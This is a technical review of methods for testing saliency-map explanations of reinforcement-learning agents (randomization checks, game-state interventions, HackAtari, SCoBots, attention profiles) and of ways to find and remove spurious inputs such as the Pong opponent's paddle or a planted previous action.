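Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps are largely independent of the model, but their table gives some reason for caution. The networks that had never seen a watermark fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared, even when the marks were equally common on cats and dogs. The watermark must have affected their outputs, so highlighting it was partly correct. The networks trained with watermarks on half of each class may also have used the mark as a suppressor, to correct the pixels underneath it. The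 first group still scored 0.79 without the watermark's help, so it relied on the shortcut only in part. A stronger shortcut might have produced a larger difference between the maps.

The hint-pixel study had much the same design, with informative marks for one group and uninformative marks for the other, but its maps clearly differed between the groups. One possible reason is that the hints revealed almost the entire answer. Another is that blur maps compare the network's outputs directly and don't multiply anything by pixel values. Clark and colleagues tested neither blur maps nor game-playing agents, but they point out that objects that matter in Atari games often contrast sharply with a plain background, so a map could highlight the right objects merely because they stand out. A designer can check this for a suspected cue by training a control agent with the cue scrambled, as in the hint-pixel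 study, and comparing the two agents' maps.

### Randomizing the network's weights

Another way to test whether a map describes the network is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this check on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They randomized one layer after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps for 1,000 frames of each game.

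The tests used the blur method, SARFA, RISE, occlusion and LIME. Occlusion covers one square at a time with a single colour, and LIME hides combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results. Most of the maps changed considerably. LIME did poorly on one measure of similarity, probably because its maps always show the edges of the same segments.

The blur maps were the main exception. They changed relatively little when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer, which most directly affects the agent's choice. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. But the maps depended much more on the output layer when the researchers measured only the change in the chosen action's output instead of summing the changes for all actions.

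An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the layer before the output has two units. Blurring the ball changes the first unit by 1, and blurring the timer changes the second by 1. The logit for "up" equals the first unit, and the logit for "down" equals the second. Under the original formula, which sums over both actions, the ball and the timer each score ½. If the output weights are swapped, so that "up" depends on the timer and "down" on the ball, both scores are still ½, although the score for "up" alone would move from the ball to the timer.

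This weakness doesn't undermine the hint-pixel result. The control agents could have learned to discard the random pixels in earlier layers, in which case blurring them would barely change the output.

A method that passes the randomization check may still be inaccurate, so Huber and colleagues added a second test. They hid the whole frame and revealed it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the agent's original output should return quickly. The results depended heavily on how they hid the pixels. When they used black and measured the chosen action's advantage over the policy's average, SARFA was the best method in three of the four games. When they used random noise, randomly generated maps did better than the standard versions of all the methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. SARFA and occlusion did better on the noise test when they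 used noise or grey to make their maps, but those maps did about as badly as random ones on the test with black.

Huber and colleagues also noticed that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the game's score display, while all the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how much reward to expect, so it can raise or lower the agent's estimates for all actions together, and SARFA ignores changes of that kind. A designer using one of the other methods could easily mistake the highlighted score for a shortcut that affects which action the agent chooses.

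### What maps add to people's understanding

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Before each decision, they predicted which of four quadrants the agent would attack, and then they saw what it did. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. Reward bars split the agent's expected reward by source, such as damage to enemy or friendly forts. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

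People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, those who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

The saliency maps and reward bars helped people notice different things. Fifteen participants mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, and ten of them had seen maps. Eight participants found a fault in the agent's estimates, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent expected large penalties for attacking friendly units, even though after training it apparently attacked them only when it had no alternative. It had learned these estimates while it was still taking some actions at random. A saliency map can show which objects affect such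 an estimate, but not whether the estimate is wrong.

Neither kind of explanation consistently improved predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group got better with practice. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, which suggests they had too much information to process. The agent had no planted shortcut, so the study measures general understanding rather than people's ability to find spurious inputs.

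In another user study, published in 2021, Huber, Weitz, André and Amir combined saliency maps with strategy summaries, which show how an agent behaves in a few selected situations. They measured people's understanding of the agent, their trust and their satisfaction. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that the study found saliency maps lacking as explanations of individual actions, and therefore combines the summaries with reward bars instead. In their benchmark, Huber and colleagues also acknowledge that showing people only a saliency map may not be enough, though they expect maps to remain useful as parts of more elaborate explanations.

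Puri and colleagues tested whether maps highlighting the pieces that mattered to a chess program's solution could help people solve chess puzzles. They found SARFA's maps easier for people to interpret than earlier ones. But Huber and colleagues point out that comparing a map with the pieces experts consider important measures its agreement with human reasoning, not its faithfulness to the program. When a policy relies on a spurious input, this comparison can favour the wrong map. A faithful map of the network that brakes when its dashboard light comes on would highlight the light, but a driving instructor who had marked the pedestrian as important would score that map poorly.

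## Tests that change the game

Changing something in the game and seeing whether the policy plays differently is a more direct test than comparing a saliency map with an expert's expectations. Researchers have done this with several Atari agents whose maps seemed to have an obvious meaning, and that meaning was often wrong or incomplete.

### Changing the picture or changing the state

An Atari game keeps its state in memory, including the position of every object, the score and the number of lives left, and draws each frame from that state. Blur maps change a frame after the game has drawn it. Blurring the ball in Pong leaves its position in memory unchanged, so the game continues unaffected. Moving the ball in memory changes both the frame and what happens next in the game.

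*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) sorts such changes by what they affect. The "concept" in the table is whatever the researcher's claim is about, such as a gap in Breakout's brick wall.

| Type of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirroring the screen from left to right |
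| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention unintentionally changes things besides its target. Whether an intervention is fat-hand depends on the claim being tested. Sliding the bricks sideways in Breakout keeps the gap but changes its distance from the paddle, so it is a suitable test of a claim about gaps but would be a poor one for a claim about distance.

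Atrey and colleagues object that most saliency methods distort the image in ways the game never would. Claims about agents also tend to concern objects and events, and changing pixels doesn't necessarily change either. If researchers change the game's state instead, the game draws the new frame itself and the agent can play on from it, so researchers can measure the effect on reward over hundreds of steps.

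However, changing the game's state can also change the task. Deleting the opponent from Pong, for example, would leave nothing to return the ball. A cleaner test of whether a policy uses the opponent's position is to make the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, so that only the policy's information changes.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues also examined how often researchers test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took a highlighted region to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also tried to explain what the agent was doing. They supported only three of the claims with further experimental evidence.

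Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its routes, so they placed an extra pellet next to a familiar one. The agent did not eat the extra pellet and repeated its moves from training. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangular formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept trying to shoot from the left edge, although this no longer cleared them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They let it play several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

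Some of the other claims are hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would disprove this. Other claims were testable but had not been tested. Zahavy and colleagues suspected in 2016 that a Breakout agent relied on the displayed score, the only thing that distinguishes the game's second screen from its first. They suggested training an agent without the score pixels but left this for later work.

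To make claims easier to test, Atrey and colleagues recommend a template:

{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the timer in Sonic (X), the claim could be that the agent has learned a link between the timer's reading and the character's position in the level (R), and therefore jumps at the same readings in every run (B). Unlike the claim that the agent "looks at the timer", this one makes a specific prediction, that the jumps will go wrong if someone stops the timer.

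### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

Atrey and colleagues then tested three of their own hypotheses on agents for Breakout and Amidar. They trained the agents with A2C, which, like PPO, learns from the current policy's attempts. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers read and set the position of every object. For each altered state, they computed gradient maps, blur maps and object-based maps, and they measured an object's saliency as the average within a box around it.

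The first hypothesis was the well-known idea that agents playing Breakout learn to identify tunnels through the wall of bricks and aim at them. A tunnel lets the ball get behind the wall and destroy many bricks from above. Saliency maps often light up around tunnels, which suggests that the hypothesis is right. If it is, a tunnel should stay about equally salient wherever it is. The researchers slid the bricks sideways, and the tunnel's saliency fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear.

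The result rules out a general response to tunnels, at least for this agent. It doesn't rule out aiming, because the researchers compared maps and did not measure where the paddle sent the ball. The agent may aim at a tunnel only where its own play usually opens one, which would be a habit tied to location, like the maze agent's fixed routes.

The second test used Amidar, in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The game runs the same way every time, so the agent could have learned which action goes with which score, much as the Sonic agent could have used the timer. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 runs. They then calculated how closely the change in reward tracked the change in the score's saliency, both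 relative to normal play. These are the correlations for the object-based maps:

| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

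All four changes affected the reward, to different degrees and typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual course throughout. Even the strongest correlation between reward and saliency accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation (0.274² ≈ 0.075). The paper's main text describes all but one of the correlations as insignificant, but its table shows that three of the four are significant. With 1,000 time steps, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so its size is more informative. Part of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled deaths. They set saliency to zero once an agent had died and carried its last reward forward, so every early death changed both quantities together.

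This result only partly undermines saliency maps. They marked the score as important, and changing the score did harm the agent's play, so a designer could have used them to see that the score deserved a closer look. But they couldn't show how the policy used the score, and therefore which changes would do the most harm.

The third hypothesis came from saliency maps of Amidar, in which enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. The researchers first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared the saliency of each of the five enemies with its distance from the player. With object-based maps, they found no consistent relationship. They then moved enemies closer or farther away by hand. The correlations between distance and saliency were all between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant.

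In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so the impression from watching had some basis. When the researchers deliberately moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant effect, with a correlation of −0.13. Distance and saliency may therefore have varied together in ordinary play for some other reason, such as where on the board close encounters tend to happen. The test shows only that an enemy's brightness on the map is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, not that the agent ignored its enemies.

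Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but can't explain behaviour on their own. Because they chose hypotheses that looked interesting or popular, their three cases can't show how often maps mislead. They also warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes to an agent with memory, because the memory could carry the effects of one change into the next.

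### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Pong policy that reads only the opponent's height was hypothetical in earlier examples, but similar policies exist. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on images from Pong, and the agents won by about 16 points on average, where the largest possible margin is 21. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which gave no reason for suspicion.

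The researchers found the fault with a second type of agent that they had designed to be readable. They call these agents SCoBots, for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot chooses an action in stages:

1. A detector lists the objects in the frame with their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one.
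3. A small neural network, trained with PPO, learns to choose an action from these numbers.
4. After training, an algorithm called VIPER converts the network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests such as "is this distance greater than 15 pixels?"

Anyone can follow the path through the tree for a given frame. In Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and depended little on the ball. The researchers therefore examined the opponent more closely and found that the game makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions in every tenth frame. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

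A readable tree describes only the agent it came from, and the image-based agents could have learned a different rule. Delfosse and colleagues therefore ran both types of agent in a version of Pong where the opponent keeps playing but is invisible. Both fell to the level of random play, and agents trained with DQN also collapsed. In a second version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball, which breaks the link between its height and the ball's.

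The researchers fixed the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new SCoBots won ordinary Pong by 17.5 points on average, compared with 17.2 for those that could use the opponent, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. The researchers observed that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is by hitting steep shots that are hard to catch. An agent therefore does not need this input to play Pong, in the sense defined earlier.

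Two features of the experiment make this repair easier than usual. First, the agents got nearly error-free object positions from the emulator's memory instead of the image. In a separate test, the researchers hid 5 per cent of the objects at random and added errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Object-based agents that kept their neural network still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. Second, each object has its own entry in the list, so deleting the opponent is trivial. The researchers did not repair the image-based agents, which would have required removing the paddle from every frame.

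The comparison between the old and new SCoBots also isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers removed several other inputs from the Pong agents at the same time, including colours and some of the relations. These deletions make small differences in score harder to explain, but they don't affect the main finding, since an agent that receives no information about the opponent can't be relying on it.

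The saliency maps may have been accurate in this case, although Delfosse and colleagues argue that it casts doubt on the faithfulness of such maps. A policy might move its paddle to the opponent's height, but only while the ball is approaching. Blurring the ball would change this policy's actions because the ball's approach determines when the paddle moves. A correct map would therefore highlight the ball and both paddles, and a person would naturally assume that the policy was following the ball. The map identifies the objects but doesn't show which of their properties the policy uses or how it combines them, both of which the decision tree made visible.

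### Simplified games

Some of the same researchers extended this approach to other games with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in memory while a game runs. For example, it can freeze the Pong opponent by repeatedly restoring its previous height whenever the ball moves towards the agent.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used the collection to ask how common such faults are. They argue that a lower score in a harder game proves little, because people would also do worse. They therefore chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The paper's full list contains 32 altered games based on 17 originals, although the paper gives the number as 30 in one place.

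They tested agents trained with six algorithms that learn from images: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. Each agent had learned only on the original game, usually for 200 million frames, or roughly 900 hours of play. The table gives typical scores in the original and altered games for three of the algorithms.

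| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders: shields move by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
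| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road without being hit by a car. Crossing is trivial when the cars are stopped, yet most of the agents hardly managed it.

To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and express the change as a fraction of the original result:

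change = [(altered − random) − (original − random)] / |original − random|

Random play is measured separately in each version of the game. If random play scores about −20.7 in both versions of Pong, the PPO agent's lead over it falls from 38.7 points to 5.7, a drop of 85 per cent.

The human comparison covered 15 of the games, with one altered version of each. People recruited online practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The description of the study lists 128 participants and the results list 134, with at least eight for each game. Participants' scores rose on the altered version in 13 games, drastically in 11 of them. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it alters the maze. IMPALA's agents lost more than half their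 performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other image-based agents lost more.

Agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image did better, though not consistently. Colour changes barely affected them. SCoBots lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops for the object-based agents. Replacing pixels with objects therefore removes one source of misleading inputs but leaves others, as the original Pong SCoBots had already shown.

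The claim that agents fail systematically needs qualifying, because several scores in the table rose and IMPALA's agents kept most of their Pong score with the frozen opponent. The 95 per cent intervals for their scores in the two versions of Pong overlap. Reliance on the opponent's paddle is therefore common but not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting and correcting its training data may help, but their comparison can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the agents.

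### What a drop in score proves

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents whose scores collapse when the game is made easier must have learned shortcuts. The collapse shows that a policy depends on something the change affected, but it has at least three possible explanations, and each requires a different repair.

One explanation is that the policy relies on a misleading proxy, such as the opponent in Pong. The game still contains the relevant input, and a policy that used that input would keep working. Removing the proxy and retraining is a sensible fix.

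A policy may also fail because the changed input is unfamiliar. The agents in these studies usually receive greyscale frames, where colouring the ball red changes its brightness. A policy that identifies the ball by its brightness may then lose track of it, even though it was using the right object. Removing the ball from the input would make things worse because the policy needs to see it, so training with many colours would be a better repair. The brightness could still be called a spurious input if the designer cares about changes of colour, but it is a property of the ball and can't be masked like a separate object.

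The Kangaroo result probably has a third explanation, which is a flawed reward rather than misleading inputs. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that an agent earns more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. If the monkeys are removed, an agent with this strategy has nothing left to punch, and its score falls to zero. Delfosse and colleagues got their SCoBots to complete the level by adding a reward for moving towards the young kangaroo.

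Comparing agents with people helps to show that an altered game is still playable, but it can't show which of these explanations is right. People have a lifetime of experience with objects that change colour, while the agents have seen only one version of one game. The study's design also favours people in two ways. They played the altered game last, after up to half an hour of practice, and no comparison group played the original a third time, so some of their improvement may be due to practice, although tiredness could have worked against it. They were also beginners with room to improve, whereas a DQN agent that already wins Pong by 19 points can gain at most 2.

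A better test checks a prediction that only one explanation supports. Suppose the Pong opponent freezes at height 0 while the ball flies towards height 3. A policy that follows the opponent should move its paddle to 0. A policy that follows the ball but performs badly in unfamiliar frames should have no particular tendency to move there. Both policies miss the ball, so final scores can't distinguish them, but recording the paddle's position would.

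The Pong case is still convincing because the decision tree, the invisible-opponent test and the retrained agents all support the same explanation. For most of the other games in HackAtari, the only evidence is the drop in performance.

### Adding up saliency by object

Critics of saliency maps often object that people look at a few frames and make up a story. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond by turning the maps into numbers and following them through training. They call the result an attention profile, although their networks have no attention layer and the numbers come from saliency methods. They compute it as follows:

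1. Collect 50 game situations and label which pixels belong to which object.
2. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to find how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributes to the output, and keep the units that together account for 90 per cent.
3. For each of these units, compute a saliency map and add up the values of all the pixels in each object.
4. Multiply each object's total by the unit's contribution, add up the results, and average over the 50 situations.

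In symbols, the score of object o is

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where X is the set of situations, Rₖ is the contribution of unit k, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the saliency of the object for that unit. Suppose one situation has two important units, with contributions of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball's saliency is 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The ball then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36.

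Using the same 50 situations throughout guards against methods that only highlight sharp edges. Because the pictures don't change, any change in the profile during training must come from the network.

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, saliency first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before the agents' results noticeably improved. The algorithms then diverged, and the bricks ended up with about 60 per cent of total saliency for DQN and the related QR-DQN, but about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO.

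Prompted by this difference, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all their reward at points during training, while those trained with A2C and PPO were hardly affected. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which cover a similar number of pixels, and none of the agents did measurably worse. It is therefore unlikely that just any unfamiliar colour would have caused the failure. The profile had also correctly identified which agents were vulnerable.

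They also looked for the cause by varying how many past experiences DQN and QR-DQN stored, from 100 to 1,000,000, with three agents for each setting. Larger stores raised the bricks' share from about 25 to about 60 per cent. DQN agents with smaller stores coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. In the icy maze, however, DQN agents did better with a larger store, so storing less experience does not always make a policy more robust.

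The finding about bricks doesn't hold for all DQN agents. In the HackAtari tests, DQN's score did not fall when all the bricks turned red. The two studies used differently trained agents and may have used different colours. A new colour with similar brightness to the original makes little difference in a greyscale frame.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers built their own version of Pong with up to two balls. Hitting the second ball earned some agents a point and others nothing. The profiles of agents rewarded for hitting the second ball favoured that ball, while the other agents' profiles favoured the first. The researchers then gave 20 agents of each type 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls, and the agents mostly went for the more salient one. Even agents that earned nothing for the second ball gave it some saliency and sometimes went after it, so the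 profiles had revealed an unrewarded object that influenced behaviour.

Other conclusions in the paper have less experimental support. In one task, a simulated arm with 26 muscles has to press the button whose colour matches a display. The profiles gave more weight to the arm's sense of its own position than to vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorized where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random. The buttons became significantly more salient. This shows that the task shapes the profile, but testing whether the original agents had memorized the positions would require moving the buttons in front of those agents. The new agents also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill too.

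The same limitation applies to a check on colour in the two-ball game. The researchers swapped the colours of the balls and trained new agents, whose profiles followed the same pattern as before. The colours therefore don't determine which ball an agent learns to favour. An agent that has learned to favour the white ball might still follow the colour if someone swapped the colours after training.

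The profile also depends on which objects are labelled. In the two-ball game, the gradient and blur methods placed more than 60 per cent of their saliency on the background, which the standard profile leaves out. The main results held with these methods, but a shortcut outside the labelled objects would not appear in any profile.

The custom Pong game would have been a good place to look for the fault that Delfosse and colleagues had found, because the opponent is always at the same height as the first ball and an agent could follow either one. The saliency profiles track both, and the opponent's paddle gains saliency before the agent's own paddle does. This order is compatible with agents that use the opponent as a proxy for the ball and with agents that simply monitor it. The paper describes no experiment that hides or freezes the opponent, so the profiles can't show which of these the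 agents had learned to do.

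## Removing inputs and retraining

Delfosse and colleagues could repair their Pong agents by deleting the opponent's paddle from the input because they knew it was at fault and it was a separate entry in their object list. Designers who don't know which input to delete can search for it. If they can't separate it from the rest of an image, they can edit the trained network or train the policy to ignore part of the image. Each of these methods works on only some kinds of spurious input.

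### Planting the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested causal confusion by giving imitation learners the expert's previous action as an extra input. Like the dashboard brake light, this input tends to predict the expert's next action. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, they drew a small number on each frame to show the previous action.

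Policies with and without the extra input had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, and all of them predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others or never played as well. The Pong result mentioned earlier, in which better prediction accompanied worse play, comes from these tests.

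The same pattern appears in a 2019 experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, from which de Haan and colleagues reproduce a table. Two networks of the same design learned to drive in the video game GTA V from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
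| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts, so the network with history predicted the expert better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. It is weaker than the evidence from their own experiments, because a history of positions contains much more than past actions and nobody tested which part misled the network. The collision counts also varied widely, with a spread of 5.72 around the mean of 6.49.

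Correlations in the demonstrations can't show which input to delete. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two inputs the expert used shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. A designer who deleted the input with the weakest association would delete one that the expert needed. A more careful test measures how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs scored below 0.03 bits on this test, because the previous state and action largely determine the current state. A designer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that none of the three inputs affected the expert.

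### One network for every mask

De Haan and colleagues therefore search for the right mask by trying masks out. If a policy has n inputs and each can be visible or hidden, there are 2ⁿ possible masks, which for 30 inputs is more than a billion. Training a separate policy for each is impossible, so they train a single network that works with any mask:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of inputs, and G is a mask of ones and zeros that marks which inputs are visible. Each training example gets a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the visible inputs. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero. Because the policy is trained with random masks, hiding an input doesn't give it a replacement value it has never seen.

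If trial runs are possible, the search for the best mask works as follows:

1. Draw a mask at random, with a preference for inputs that have high weights. All weights start at zero.
2. Let the policy play one episode with this mask and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from which inputs were visible, and use its coefficients as the new weights.
4. Repeat, and finally keep the inputs with positive weights.

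Suppose a driving policy gets a reward of 100 when it is shown only the road, 20 when it is shown the road and the brake light, and 0 when it is shown only the light or nothing. Each input's weight is the average change in reward from showing it. Showing the road adds 100 without the light and 20 with it, so its weight is 60. Showing the light changes the reward by 0 without the road and by −80 with it, so its weight is −40. The search therefore keeps the road and hides the light. With 30 inputs, it estimates only 30 weights and a constant.

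If an expert is available, the search can use the expert's answers in place of reward. The researchers collect situations the policy reaches under random masks and pick those where its actions vary most from mask to mask. They ask the expert what to do in these situations and score each mask by how well the policy's actions under that mask match the answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward needed only tens of episodes to come close to the performance of policies that had never received the previous action. The chosen masks hid the previous action and kept the inputs that the expert used. When it saw every input, the network trained with random masks did better than ordinary imitation but much worse than it did with the chosen mask. Asking the expert questions also led to the correct masks in both tasks. DAgger, an older method that asks the expert about situations the learner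 encounters, needed hundreds of questions to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

In all three Atari games, the search by reward found policies that clearly outperformed those using every input. Querying the expert was ineffective in these games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to agreement with an expert being an imperfect substitute for reward.

### What the search cannot remove

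A mask can delete the previous action only if that action isn't mixed with other inputs. De Haan and colleagues tested this in MountainCar by applying a fixed random rotation to the three inputs, so that each new input was a blend of the old ones. The rotated inputs contain the same information, but no mask can hide the previous action without also hiding part of the car's state. With the rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when the mask was chosen by reward and from −140 to −165 when it was chosen by asking the expert.

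Pixels have the same problem, so for the Atari games the researchers first trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into 30 or 50 numbers and reconstructs the frame from them. They used a version that encourages each number to represent a different aspect of the picture. Working from compressed frames made the policy play somewhat worse. To see what the search had kept in Pong, they replaced the hidden numbers with random values and reconstructed the frame. The ball and both paddles stayed the same, but the digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable.

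The search had therefore removed the planted digit but kept the opponent's paddle, which Delfosse and colleagues later found to be a proxy for the ball. A made-up example shows why a search based on reward can keep such a proxy. Suppose the policy scores 18 if it sees the ball, the opponent's paddle or both, and −21 if it sees neither. Each input then raises the score by 39 when the other is hidden and by 0 when the other is visible. Averaging these gives each input a weight of 19.5, so the search keeps both.

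This limits what mask search can do for reinforcement learning. An imitation learner that copies the previous action plays badly as soon as it acts on its own, so the mistake shows up as low reward. Training on reward already corrects the worst shortcuts of this kind, and those that remain earn reward in the original game. To find them, the designer would have to run the search in a changed game, such as Pong with an opponent that freezes, and would need some idea of which change to make.

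### Choosing where demonstrations start

One version of the search needs an expert who answers questions, and the other needs reward from trial runs. Either may be unavailable. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither, as long as the experimenter can choose the state in which each demonstration begins.

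They assume that the expert reacts only to inputs that reflect the real state of the system. If an input affects the expert's actions, some part of the state must then be statistically related to both the input and an action. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state and record what the expert does.
2. For each input, look for a starting state variable that is related both to the input and to an expert action within a fixed number of steps.
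3. If no such variable exists, mask the input.

The random start matters because a simulator's starting conditions can be correlated with each other. Suppose the same seed sets whether the dashboard light is on at the start and how far away the pedestrian is. The pedestrian's distance is then related to both the light and the expert's braking, so the method would keep the light. If the experimenter draws the distance independently of the seed, the distance is no longer related to the light, and the method can mask the light.

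Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method never masks an input that affects the expert's actions. This holds only if the statistical test detects every real relation, and their test, based on Hoeffding's D statistic, is certain to do so only in the limit of unlimited data. The guarantee also does not rule out keeping spurious inputs. For example, a pedestrian's position determines both the pedestrian's shadow and the driver's braking, so the method would keep the shadow even if the driver never looks at it.

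They apply the method to imitation in two small control tasks, CartPole and Reacher. The method has no obvious counterpart for a policy that learned from reward, since there is no expert to observe. Treating the suspect policy as the expert doesn't help, because the method assumes the expert isn't using spurious information.

### Deleting inputs that the designer already knows

Removal is simplest if the designer already knows which inputs are spurious. The December 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues includes a demonstration called CausalPPO on CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent needs four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The researchers added eight more that encoded the best action during training and turned into random noise in the test. Ordinary PPO received all 12, and CausalPPO received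 only the four it needed.

| Pole | PPO: training conditions → test | CausalPPO: training conditions → test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 → 15 | 500 → 500 |
| Twice as long | 460 → 23 | 487 → 487 |
| Three times as heavy | 490 → 14 | 346 → 347 |

The survey reports that CausalPPO removes 99.8 to 100 per cent of the performance gap between training and test conditions. This result was inevitable because the test changes only inputs that CausalPPO never receives. The experiment shows how completely PPO can depend on a shortcut, but it doesn't test a way of finding one, because the designer must specify in advance which inputs are core and which are spurious.

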